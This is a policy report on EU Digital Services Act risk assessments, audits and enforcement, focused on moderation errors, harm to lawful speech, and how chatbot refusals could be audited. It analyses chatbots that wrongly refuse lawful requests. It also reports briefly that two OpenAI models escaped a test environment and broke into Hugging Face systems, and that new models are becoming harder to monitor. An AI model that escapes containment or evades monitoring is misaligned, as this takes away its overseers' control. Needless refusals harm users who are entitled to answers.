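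X (2025) rated the probability of harm to freedom of expression as "almost certain" but its severity as low. This made the risk medium before safety measures, and X placed it in the lowest of three priority tiers after taking those measures into account. X based the probability on how many accounts and posts it had acted against for abuse, hateful conduct and violent content, because harassment can frighten people into silence. Those counts are poor evidence of how often X removes lawful posts by mistake. X rated the severity as low partly because users can appeal, and partly because most users it acts against can keep posting on the platform.

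Google makes a similar argument about YouTube comments. To protect children from predators, its automated systems "cast a wide net" and delete many comments that may be innocent. Google says it chooses to "err on the side of safety" and notes that most people whose comments it removes keep their accounts. Protecting children is a strong reason to remove comments, and comments matter less than videos. But a company that counts only lost accounts can delete any number of lawful messages and still report little harm to expression. By that measure, a chatbot's refusal would not count as harm, since the user can always ask something else.

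Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is one of the few companies that explain what they mean by a proportionate measure. According to the Oversight Board's review, Meta mainly weighs the money and effort it must spend against the risk. It considers people's rights when they conflict with a measure, but its definition does not include whether a milder measure would work as well.

These ratings are hard to compare across companies. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that in the 2024 reports Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X on five. A risk that one company rates "medium" may be rated "low" by another.

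### How often moderation is wrong

In *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group in The Hague, examines whether companies consider how their safety measures affect fundamental rights, as the DSA requires. ECNL compared the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with recommendations it had written with the digital rights group Access Now. By the third round, more companies acknowledged that automated moderation could harm expression, but ECNL found no rigorous analysis of this in any of the reports.

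Facebook's 2025 report is typical. Meta writes that harm to expression "can manifest" through the removal of posts that break no rule, through excessive penalties, or through reviewers and software that misunderstand a dialect. It also lists the failure to remove posts that do break the rules. ECNL objects that Meta describes what could go wrong without reporting whether it did that year, or how often.

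Some relevant figures exist, mostly in separate transparency reports:

| Service | Published figure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, first half of 2025 | 247,357 of 483,750 complaints led to a reversal (51%) | Mistakes that nobody appealed |
| TikTok, first half of 2025 | About 1.3 million restored items from over 3 million complaints (43%) | Mistakes that nobody appealed |
| X, labels that limit a post's reach, July 2024 to June 2025 | Users appealed about 2% of labels, and 1% of these appeals succeeded | Whether the other 98% were correct |
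| Google Discover, a feed of suggested pages | Filters for racy, commercial, violent and profane content were right 73–90% of the time | How much the lost pages mattered to readers |

ECNL concludes that YouTube and TikTok were wrong in about half of the appealed cases. The error rate for all their removals may be lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. TikTok also reports that its automated moderation is over 98% accurate, and the two figures could both be true. If TikTok made 65 million decisions, a 2% error rate would mean 1.3 million mistakes. But ECNL is right that a company with so many successful appeals should discuss them in its risk report, and neither company did so properly.

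X draws too strong a conclusion from its appeals figures. For every 10,000 posts X labels, users appeal about 200 labels and win two of the appeals. X concludes that about 99% of its labels are correct, but this assumes that the 9,800 labels nobody appealed were as accurate as the 200 that X checked again. Some users may not have noticed the label, or may not have thought an appeal was worth the trouble.

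Google's figure for Discover is more useful because it does not depend on appeals. Google filtered out pages for violence over 19 million times. If its filter was right between 73% and 90% of the time, it wrongly kept a page out of someone's feed roughly 2 to 5 million times. The page was still available through search, so the harm was usually small. Google presents the percentages as a measure of effectiveness and does not use them to estimate lost speech.

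Companies also use removals as evidence of success. ECNL cites ten places in TikTok's 2025 report where the company calls its rate of proactive removals a positive sign that its moderation works. A system that deleted more lawful videos could score better on this measure. The rate also doesn't measure how much illegal content TikTok missed, so it's a poor measure of safety as well as of the effect on speech.

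### Did the law cause the measures?

Free-expression advocates claim that companies respond to the risk duties by restricting speech. Companies describe many restrictions in their reports but rarely say whether the DSA caused them. Google writes that many of its longstanding commitments already address the risks in the law. In 2025 it raised the minimum age for livestreaming on YouTube from 13 to 16 and tightened its rules on gambling videos. It describes its measures as "consistent with" the DSA, which does not show whether it would have taken them without the law. The Oversight Board's *Why Freedom of Expression Must Be the Centerpiece of Systemic Risk Assessments* criticizes companies for hardly ever writing, in the first round, whether an assessment had revealed a new risk or led to a new measure.

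Many of the measures also stop short of removal. Google Search mainly ranks reliable pages higher and leaves less reliable ones available further down. X prefers to limit the reach of many posts that break its rules, and says that it protects expression by allowing anonymous accounts. It also argues that hiding who liked a post helps people who feared a hostile reaction. But demotion still harms speech when it makes a post so hard to find that few people see it.

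### Meta's looser rules on hate speech

In early 2025 Meta loosened its rules to allow more derogatory language, particularly about immigrants and transgender people. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, compared that year's risk reports with the previous ones and found that Meta had changed the name of the "hate speech" risk to "hateful conduct", the term in its new rules. Meta told the EU's regulators that it wanted to allow more public debate and reduce mistaken removals. It also said it had assessed the risks of the change beforehand and taken suitable measures against them.

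A company with full duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) allowed more lawful speech and used its risk assessment to defend the decision. It had a legal basis for this, because the law treats needless removal as a risk to expression. Risk assessments therefore do not push companies only towards removal.

The case is weaker evidence against the milder claim that the duties make companies more cautious than they would be without them. Meta changed its rules when President Trump's administration was pressing platforms to moderate less, and that pressure may have outweighed the DSA's. Meta might have gone further in Europe without the law. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States at about the same time, but its 2025 report to the EU still lists fact-checking as a safety measure, though less prominently than before. The DSA may explain this difference, but the report does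 not prove it.

Meta's reasoning is hard to check because its public report omits the full assessment behind the change. Meta concluded that its measures were "reasonable, proportionate, and effective", a phrase from the DSA that could equally defend a stricter rule. If a company can justify whatever it had already decided, the assessments restrict speech less than the advocates fear and protect it less than the DSA's defenders hope.

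Other American companies also changed their rules or their wording. YouTube removed gender identity from its hate speech policy, and LinkedIn dropped its bans on misgendering transgender people and on using their former names. Bernard found neither change in the companies' risk reports. Google replaced "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information" throughout the parts he compared. TikTok, then based outside the United States, instead added gender identity to its hate speech categories and described its fact-checking in more detail. All of these companies were under the same European duty, so it cannot explain these differences.

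OpenAI's future reports on ChatGPT could have similar omissions. A company that can leave out a change to a published rule can even more easily leave out a change to a model's training, because outsiders cannot see it.

### Generative AI in the 2026 reports

Bernard found surprisingly little new material on generative AI in the 2025 reports, apart from Google's. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) write that a year later companies considered generative AI in connection with every kind of harm. Their searchable library of the reports, which AI assistants can use, matches exact words, so it can miss passages that use different terms.

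Most of the platforms' examples concern harmful content that people make with AI. AliExpress, an online marketplace, reported that fake reviews had become harder to tell from real ones. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. X discussed fake intimate images mostly as something made elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating X's own chatbot, Grok, over such images.

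Google added risks that come closer to ordinary chatbot conversations, including people using AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm and people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. A company could respond to the first risk with a helpline number and a careful answer, or by refusing to discuss the subject. Refusing might leave someone in distress without help, and would also stop a student who is writing about suicide prevention from getting an answer. The AI risks that Scott and Jahangir describe do not include a chatbot withholding a lawful answer.

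### What outside reviewers found

ECNL names five gaps in the reports:

- Companies do not explain how they identified each risk or decided how severe and likely it was.
- They examine harm to fundamental rights, including harm from their own safety measures, less carefully than other risks.
- They give too little data to support their claims.
- They do not explain how advice from outside groups changed the assessment.
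- They pay too little attention to differences between countries and languages.

Language directly affects expression because moderators and software make more mistakes with unfamiliar words. X had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages. Companies also hardly discuss widely spoken languages without official EU status, such as Arabic, Turkish and Catalan.

ECNL found some progress. Most reports in the first round had no separate section on fundamental rights, and by the third round only YouTube's still lacked one. But the content had not improved much. In 2025, TikTok rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" and named the five most relevant rights, but did not explain which were most affected or how. ECNL judged the reports against its own recommendations, which call for more detail than the law does, and companies may have given the Commission information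 that is not public. However, the DSA clearly requires companies to consider how their safety measures affect people's rights, so ECNL's main criticism does not depend on its recommendations.

Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy studied how the reports covered risks to elections and civic discourse. *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025) examined the first published reports of Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X. After the reports of November 2025, the two groups' second review, *From First to Second Iteration*, found no "substantive evolution" in how companies understood or addressed these risks. ECNL adds that the companies did not respond in their reports to the groups' earlier research.

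The Oversight Board has the most to say about expression. Its October 2025 review builds on work by several organisations, including ECNL and the Knight-Georgetown Institute. It found that many companies treated the DSA's eleven example measures as a checklist, listing the measures they had taken and calling them proportionate without explaining why. Auditors mostly checked whether a company had followed a process.

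The Oversight Board blames part of this on the structure of the DSA, which lists fundamental rights as one risk among several. A company can therefore discuss expression in one section and ignore it in the others. The Board wants companies to consider expression under every heading. For example, a filter for terrorist videos may also delete a journalist's report on an attack, and a company should count that loss when it assesses the filter. The Board also shares the advocates' worry that the undefined term "systemic risk" could encourage companies to restrict too much speech.

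### The regulators' own reports

The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national authorities, to publish a yearly overview of the main risks and the best ways to reduce them. In the first, published in November 2025, the Board warned that excessive moderation by companies could harm civic discourse and freedom of expression. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, saw this as a political answer to American accusations of censorship, since it presented platforms rather than regulators as the possible threat to speech. He may be right about the motive, but companies can still cite the warning to defend leaving lawful content online.

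The European Board for Digital Services went further in its second report, of July 2026, which drew on the published assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, along with audits, transparency data and submissions from outside groups. The report described several ways in which lawful speech can disappear. Software can misread irony or cultural references, human reviewers can bring their own biases, and groups of users can file mass complaints to silence an opponent. Creators who live from advertising may also avoid a subject for fear of losing income.

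The passage on elections matters most for political speech. The regulators wrote that civic discourse is "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes public debate unpleasant or hostile. They called tolerance of opposing and controversial views an integral part of that debate, and asked for particular care with measures against lawful political speech. This reading is much narrower than free-expression advocates fear. But the passage has limited legal value because the regulators also stated that nothing in the report was guidance on how to comply, so a company that relied on it could still face an investigation.

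Watolla's main criticism is that the first report mostly compiles what companies and civil-society groups had already written. It seldom shows which source supports which claim, does not work out which risks are most common, and lists safety measures without judging whether they are proportionate or effective. Scott also calls it largely a recap. The second report organises the measures by type of service but still does not identify any as good practice, although the law calls for best practices. The regulators promise to identify some in later editions.

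Watolla also accuses the regulators of covering only harms that have already happened. This seems to be a misreading, because the sentence Watolla quotes says that the report covers risks and does not show which of them became real. The regulators' report therefore has the same gap that ECNL found in the companies' reports, since it explains how moderation might harm expression but not how often it has.

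### Proposals for better assessments

The Oversight Board wants companies to use the test that international human rights law applies to governments. The test requires a clear public rule, an accepted aim, and a necessary and proportionate measure. It comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that binds all EU countries, and closely resembles the Charter's test for limiting a right.

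A platform that wants to show fewer posts criticising postal voting before an election would first have to publish a rule that users can understand. It would need an accepted aim, such as protecting people's right to vote, and would have to consider whether a link to official information would work as well. The Oversight Board also suggests checking a sample of individual cases. If 60 of 200 demoted posts turned out to be sober arguments about the risk of fraud, the platform would know that 30% of the sample was lawful political opinion, and could weigh that against the measure's benefit.

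The test would require companies to explain choices they now merely announce, but Meta and Google could still apply it to the same post and reach different results. It is also unclear whether a company may restrict speech to suit the purpose of its service, as Google does on Maps, because that is not among the treaty's accepted aims. The Oversight Board provisionally says a company may do so if users would expect the restriction, the company explains it clearly, and no milder measure would work. Chatbot companies could use this argument often, for instance by describing their product as a neutral assistant that does not write political slogans.

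Better data would improve these reports more than better wording. ECNL wants the Commission to specify which figures companies must publish, and companies to report both the lawful content they remove and the harmful content they miss. The Oversight Board recommends using appeals to find where moderation suppresses lawful speech. It offers its own records for this, so it has an interest in the proposal. Appeals would not help much with ChatGPT, since users have no clear right under the DSA to appeal a refusal. OpenAI would have to produce the evidence itself, for example by asking the model a fixed set of lawful questions before and after each new safety measure and publishing how many the model refused or evaded.

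Eder's "virtuous loop", in which civil-society groups criticise the assessments and companies have to respond, has produced only modest results in three rounds of assessments. The new sections on fundamental rights may be a response to early criticism, but ECNL found that companies ignored published research by Amnesty International, the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, and Liberties and its partner. X did consult outsiders, but mostly governments and law enforcement authorities. Under the DSA's preamble, companies should test their assumptions with the groups most affected by their measures "where appropriate", and they have used that discretion. Criticism would be harder to ignore if companies had to answer each serious criticism in their next report and give reasons for any they rejected.

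## What auditors check, and who checks AI models

Companies have ignored much of the criticism from civil-society groups, but the DSA obliges them to answer the firms that audit them each year. These auditors can demand internal data, so they could measure how much lawful speech a platform's safeguards remove, but they have mostly checked procedures. The AI Act has no yearly audit of this kind. It relies on the AI Office, and the Code of Practice adds outside evaluators whom the companies appoint.

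### How a DSA audit works

The company chooses and pays its auditor, according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). Article 37 of the DSA (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*) sets rules meant to keep the auditor independent. The auditor must not have sold the company related services during the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the audit's result.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed audit rules. Its preamble treats outside tests of a platform's moderation system as a related service. A firm that measured a platform's moderation errors last year therefore could not audit that platform this year, even though the firm would know the subject better than most.

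An audit runs roughly like this:

1. The company describes its internal controls, meaning its own checks on whether it follows the law, and the benchmarks it uses, such as how many hours it considers "timely".
2. The auditor works out where it is most likely to reach a wrong conclusion and plans its work accordingly.
3. It tests the controls and examines evidence on each duty, including documents, data samples and interviews with staff.
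4. It tests the service itself, including its algorithms, if it has reasonable doubts or considers a test necessary.
5. It reaches a conclusion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it lacks evidence, it must explain why it can't reach one.
6. Unless the result is fully positive, the company has a month to write an implementation report. It must adopt the auditor's recommendations or give reasons for refusing and describe any alternatives.

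A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor needs only "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, and cannot enforce its recommendations.

These rules already fit chatbots fairly well. The preamble mentions chat functions built on large language models, and recommends tests in simulated environments when a company's own controls are weak. When auditors judge a safety measure, they must compare how the company handled the risk before and after introducing the measure, paying particular attention to fundamental rights. The first audit of ChatGPT is due by about January 2028.

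### Results of the first two rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in how the audit system looks.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 | 1 |
| Fully positive overall | 0 | 1 |
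| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are not very informative, because a platform that sends some notices late gets the same "negative" as one that ignores half of its legal duties. The most common failure in 2025 was a relatively minor one, with auditors giving 43% of platforms a negative conclusion on the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what was decided and how to challenge it.

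The results for single duties are more useful, but the percentages in the table leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. A platform's record can therefore improve because its auditor stops judging the difficult duties. In 2025, auditors' conclusions on the basic duty to assess systemic risks were positive in 32% of cases, positive with comments in 45% and negative in 5%. In the other 18% they reached no conclusion, mostly because the Commission was investigating the platform.

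### X replaces a critical auditor

The consultancy FTI Consulting audited the platform X for the year to August 2024, and its *Independent Audit* (2024) was unusually critical. X had finished its first risk assessment late, and FTI found X's safety measures ineffective, partly because X did not measure whether they worked. FTI also recommended that X assess the risks of each of its recommendation algorithms and of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some posts online but shows them to fewer people.

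According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, FTI wanted X to examine this policy as a possible source of risk as well as a safeguard. Such an assessment could support stricter rules, because the posts may do harm by staying up, or looser ones, because the limits may hide lawful opinions. In that first round, FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the systemic risk duties, and it did so even though the Commission was already investigating X over them.

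X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the investigation was still open, that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired the accounting firm BDO. Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors to withhold their conclusions, in many cases, on duties that the Commission is investigating. BDO followed this advice in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025). It reached no conclusion on 10 of the 75 duties it listed, including risk assessment, risk reduction and the fair handling of reports about illegal content. For 14 others, it looked only at how X had designed its procedures, because X reported no cases in which it had used them. Its conclusions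 on the remaining 51 were positive or positive with comments. BDO's overall opinion was negative only because of the 10 duties it had not judged.

BDO argued that it could not plan adequate tests because it did not know the Commission's reasons and criteria. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, rejects this argument, which EY and KPMG used in the first round. He points out that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and that outside scrutiny matters most where a regulator suspects a breach. Albert suspects that auditors mainly fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

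That fear has some basis. FTI had concluded that X's public archive of advertisements contained the information the law requires. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because of that archive. X had cited the audit in its defence, and the Commission addressed that argument but still found a breach (European Commission, 2026). So FTI, the most critical auditor of the first round, was apparently too lenient on one of the points that led to the fine. This is a reason to treat an audit as one opinion among several, but it doesn't justify leaving the hardest duties unaudited for years.

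The Commission has since set stricter terms for X. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for correcting the breaches. An independent auditor will check the changes, and X must carry out every recommendation, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with the Digital Services Act*. The board of national authorities still considered the audit arrangements insufficient, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X*. The plan covers advertising and researchers' access to data, but not moderation.

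### FTI's verdict on Pornhub

FTI also audits Pornhub, which again refused in its 2026 risk assessment to verify the age of all its visitors. Pornhub argued that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

The Commission has provisionally reached the same result. It opened proceedings against Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in May 2025. In March 2026 it provisionally found that all four had assessed the risks to minors too superficially and given more weight to commercial concerns (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*). Yet Stripchat was the only service with a fully positive audit in 2025 (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026,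 *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). If the Commission confirms its findings, Stripchat will have received a clean audit despite a serious failing.

The case also shows the limits of a good audit. FTI gave a clear verdict twice, but Pornhub kept its policy. Age checks can also discourage adults from viewing lawful material, and it is doubtful whether anyone weighed this properly. *Very large largely silent* (2026) studied the risk assessments of Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos and found that they dealt almost exclusively with preventing harm and did not discuss the freedoms at stake. An auditor who starts from such an assessment has little evidence about what adults would lose through age checks.

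### Auditors rarely test moderation itself

None of these analyses describes an auditor re-examining a sample of moderation decisions to see how many were wrong, or estimating how much lawful speech a platform had removed. Auditors come closest when they assess compliance with Article 14(4), which requires services to enforce their rules proportionately. In 2025, they gave 74% of services a positive conclusion on this duty and the other 26% a positive conclusion with comments. According to KPMG, auditors based these conclusions mostly on procedures they had already examined for other articles.

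YouTube was among the services that passed, although about half of its users' appeals succeeded in the first half of 2025. That success rate alone doesn't prove a breach, but it is a good reason to examine the decisions themselves.

Auditors check whether platforms publish accuracy figures. The DSA requires designated services to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language, and auditors criticised several services for leaving this out. An auditor would have to repeat the measurement to find out whether the published figures are right. The preamble of the delegated regulation recommends doing so.

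FTI tried to judge X's decisions and found signs that X treated accounts with many followers or a "verified" badge differently from others. It could not gather enough evidence to conclude whether X handled reports of illegal content diligently and objectively. In the first-round audit of Facebook, EY reached no conclusion on several articles because the Commission was investigating them. These articles protect people whose posts Meta removes, including their rights to an explanation and to complain.

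Procedures are easier to check because the standard is clear. Holznagel found that EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation, so EY used Meta's definitions of unclear terms. Meta defines "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. An auditor can check a database to see whether Meta met that limit, but must interpret the law to judge whether removing a satirical post was proportionate. EY also gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, saying that algorithms may be biased or imprecise. Holznagel considers that a reason to test them.

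The cost of testing probably matters as well. Suppose that about 2% of a platform's decisions are wrong. To estimate this rate to within one percentage point, at the usual 95% confidence level, an auditor needs a random sample of

1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 750 decisions

Repeating this for all 24 official EU languages would take about 18,000 decisions, and someone who knows the language and its politics would have to judge each one. This would be expensive but feasible for an audit of one of the world's largest companies. Platforms have little reason to pay for it voluntarily, and an auditor that insists on it might lose the client.

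The same habits could weaken an audit of ChatGPT. Albert found that in the first round, auditors advised at least three services to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. They did not say which features should have had one. An auditor could likewise ask OpenAI for a policy on testing new models without finding out whether a new model refuses more lawful questions than the old one.

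### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice has a different kind of outside check, usually before a model's release. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The company can skip this step if the model is comparably safe to one that has already proved acceptable, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The company first judges for itself whether either exception applies, though the AI Office can question its judgement.

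The evaluators should get deep access, for example to the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in practice they often get limited access, information and time. It adds that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is.

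Even generous access of this kind would reveal little about needless refusals. A version with few safeguards is right for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, because safeguards would hide that ability. But users get the version with all its safeguards, which may refuse to write a protest flyer. Someone studying such refusals would have to test that version, or preferably compare the two.

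The public also sees less than under the DSA, because the results go to the AI Office in the Model Report, which companies need not publish in full. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three civil-society groups, along with researchers and members of the European Parliament, complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results.

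### The AI Office's powers and first questions

The AI Office could do some of this checking itself under its new power to evaluate models, using its own staff or outside experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers go further than an auditor's, because a company that refuses to cooperate can be fined.

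The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Providers whose models pose systemic risks received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The AI Office has also set up a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on the models.

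The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In July 2026 two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uuk reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of these questions is about how a chatbot answers voters, so they give companies little reason to make political answers more cautious.

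*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. A team this size will probably concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It is unlikely to spend much time checking whether a model refuses harmless questions in Slovenian, especially because the AI Act does not clearly treat such refusals as a systemic risk.

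### What an audit of a chatbot's answers would measure

An auditor would need a large set of test questions, some with an obviously safe answer and some that invite a harmful one. The company should not see all the questions in advance, because it could train the model to do well on them. Reviewers would sort the answers into full answers, answers with warnings, partial answers and refusals, since counting only refusals would miss an argument that the model left out. They would easily agree that a wrong polling date is harmful, but they would often disagree about cases such as a one-sided summary of research on immigration. The auditor could have reviewers with different political views judge the same answers separately, and publish how often they disagreed.

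The audit would have to report harmful answers and wrongful refusals together. Suppose 500 of 10,000 election questions would lead to a harmful answer, and a filter blocks 80% of these and 5% of the others. It then blocks 400 harmful answers and 475 harmless ones, so more than half of the questions it blocks should have been answered. A company could truthfully report only the 80% and omit the wrongful refusals, which are the filter's main drawback.

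Averages can also hide large differences between languages. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of questions in the languages that 90% of its users speak, and 20% in all the others, the overall rate is only 3.8%. An auditor would therefore need separate results for each language, and reviewers who speak it.

The auditor could test how a model treats opposing viewpoints by using pairs of requests that differ only in position, such as a speech for a rent cap and a speech against one. The auditor would then compare how often the model refuses, how many warnings it adds and how strong its arguments are. Identical treatment is a sensible goal for requests like these, but not for factual questions where one side is wrong.

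Finally, the auditor would have to repeat the test, because companies replace their models several times a year. If a new model raised the share of wrongful refusals from 2% to 4%, the auditor would need about 1,100 different questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A yearly audit would come too late for some versions, so the company would have to run the test at every update and let the auditor check a sample.

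Such a test would show that the answers had changed, but not why. To find the cause, the auditor would need access to the company's test environment to switch off one filter or instruction at a time and see which of the earlier answers returned.

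## Whether enforcement has targeted speech or product design

Auditors can only recommend changes to a platform, while the Commission can order changes and fine the company. Its three fines under the DSA so far concern misleading badges, missing data and illegal goods. None of its published decisions orders a company to remove lawful political speech. Republicans in the US Congress argue that the Commission privately presses companies about speech, through meetings and emails that never lead to a decision.

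### Content rules and design rules

A content rule, such as a platform's ban on false claims about vaccines, depends on what people say. A design or process rule applies regardless of what they say, such as a duty to keep an archive of advertisements or to let users switch off autoplay. As a rough test, a rule concerns design or process if an inspector could check compliance without reading any posts.

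The European Board for Digital Services stressed in its first report that systemic risks concern a platform's design, functioning and large-scale effects rather than individual pieces of content, according to Pingen's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

Recommendation algorithms make it hard to separate regulation of product design from regulation of speech. Suppose 40 of the 100 videos in someone's daily feed are about loneliness because she watched a few to the end. A rule that no subject may fill more than a tenth of a feed is a design rule, since it treats all subjects alike. It would still remove 30 lawful videos about loneliness from her feed every day, and their makers would lose a viewer. If the limit applied only to loneliness, somebody would have to decide which videos are about loneliness and why that subject needs a limit. That is close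 to a content rule, even though every video stays online. A limit on videos that criticise immigration policy would work the same way.

### Three fines and a series of preliminary findings

The European Commission keeps a public list of its DSA enforcement actions. On 6 November 2026 it contained three fines and a larger number of preliminary findings. A preliminary finding is a provisional view, and the company can read the file and reply before the Commission decides. The main cases are these:

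| Company and date | Status | What the Commission objected to | Does it rest on Articles 34 and 35? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | Fine of €120 million | Misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive, too little data for researchers | No |
| TikTok, February 2026 | Preliminary | Addictive features | Yes |
| Temu, May 2026 | Fine of €200 million | A poor assessment of the risk of illegal products | Article 34 |
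| AliExpress, July 2026 | Fine of €550 million | Poor assessment and reduction of the same risk | Yes |
| TikTok, November 2026 | Preliminary | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos | Yes |
| Meta, December 2026 | Preliminary | Scam advertisements | Yes |

The Commission fined X under the articles on deceptive design, advertising archives and researchers' access to data, not under the systemic risk duties. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes findings from the 183-page decision that an inspector could establish without judging anyone's opinions. X gave paying subscribers a "verified" badge after a human check that took 53 to 79 seconds on average. Its advertising archive took 3 minutes and 20 seconds to produce a report, even an empty one, because the tool checked for updates exactly 100 times at two-second intervals. By May 2024, X had rejected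 95.8% of researchers' applications for data.

The action over the badge comes closest to targeting speech, because X also ranks paying subscribers' replies higher, which affects whose replies people see. But the Commission objected to the false impression that X had checked who these subscribers were, not to what they wrote.

The two marketplace cases do rest on the risk duties, but they concern illegal goods. In *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission mainly criticises Temu for using general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. According to the Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), AliExpress also failed to take effective measures, and its traders could get around its checks and sell products that later turned out to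 be counterfeit. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that the Commission called failures to assess and reduce risks particularly serious, but lowered the fine partly because the law was new.

Jóźwiak (2025), in *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, explained that the Commission had started with online marketplaces because detailed EU laws already specify what consumer protection means, whereas interpreting a right such as human dignity requires a value judgement. She thought the Commission was avoiding the hardest question, how to interpret systemic risks to fundamental rights. The Commission has since moved on to users' well-being, which is harder to assess than counterfeit toys, but it has made no finding about civic discourse.

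### Addictive feeds and scam advertisements

In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommendations. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission suggested switching off infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting the algorithm. Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson calling the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". An inspector can easily check whether an app has breaks or infinite scroll without reading or watching any of its content.

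The November findings on rabbit holes concern the subject of videos as well as how TikTok recommends them. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the algorithm can harm people by endlessly recommending videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the harm may come from repetition even if each video complies with TikTok's rules. TikTok already tries to break up this repetition, but it does not disclose how much it allows. It cites its removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence that its safeguards work. Isola objects that removals cannot show whether someone still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

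She would judge TikTok's measures by whether they reduce how often, and for how long, people see such runs of videos. That is a sensible measure of harm, but TikTok could improve on it only by showing some people fewer lawful videos on particular subjects. A widow who posts about grief might then lose part of her audience. This case interferes with lawful speech more than any other so far, although it does not concern politics or require TikTok to delete anything.

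On 3 December 2026, the European Commission objected in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that scam advertisements had reached Facebook and Instagram users billions of times. Many used AI to make it look as if a public figure had profited from an investment. Meta had identified the risk, which stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments. Most of the Commission's suggested remedies concern process, such as verifying advertisers, making reporting easier and exchanging warnings with banks. Detecting scams requires judging content, but fraud is illegal. A filter might also block an honest advertisement or a satirical clip of a politician, a danger the Commission did not mention when it announced its findings.

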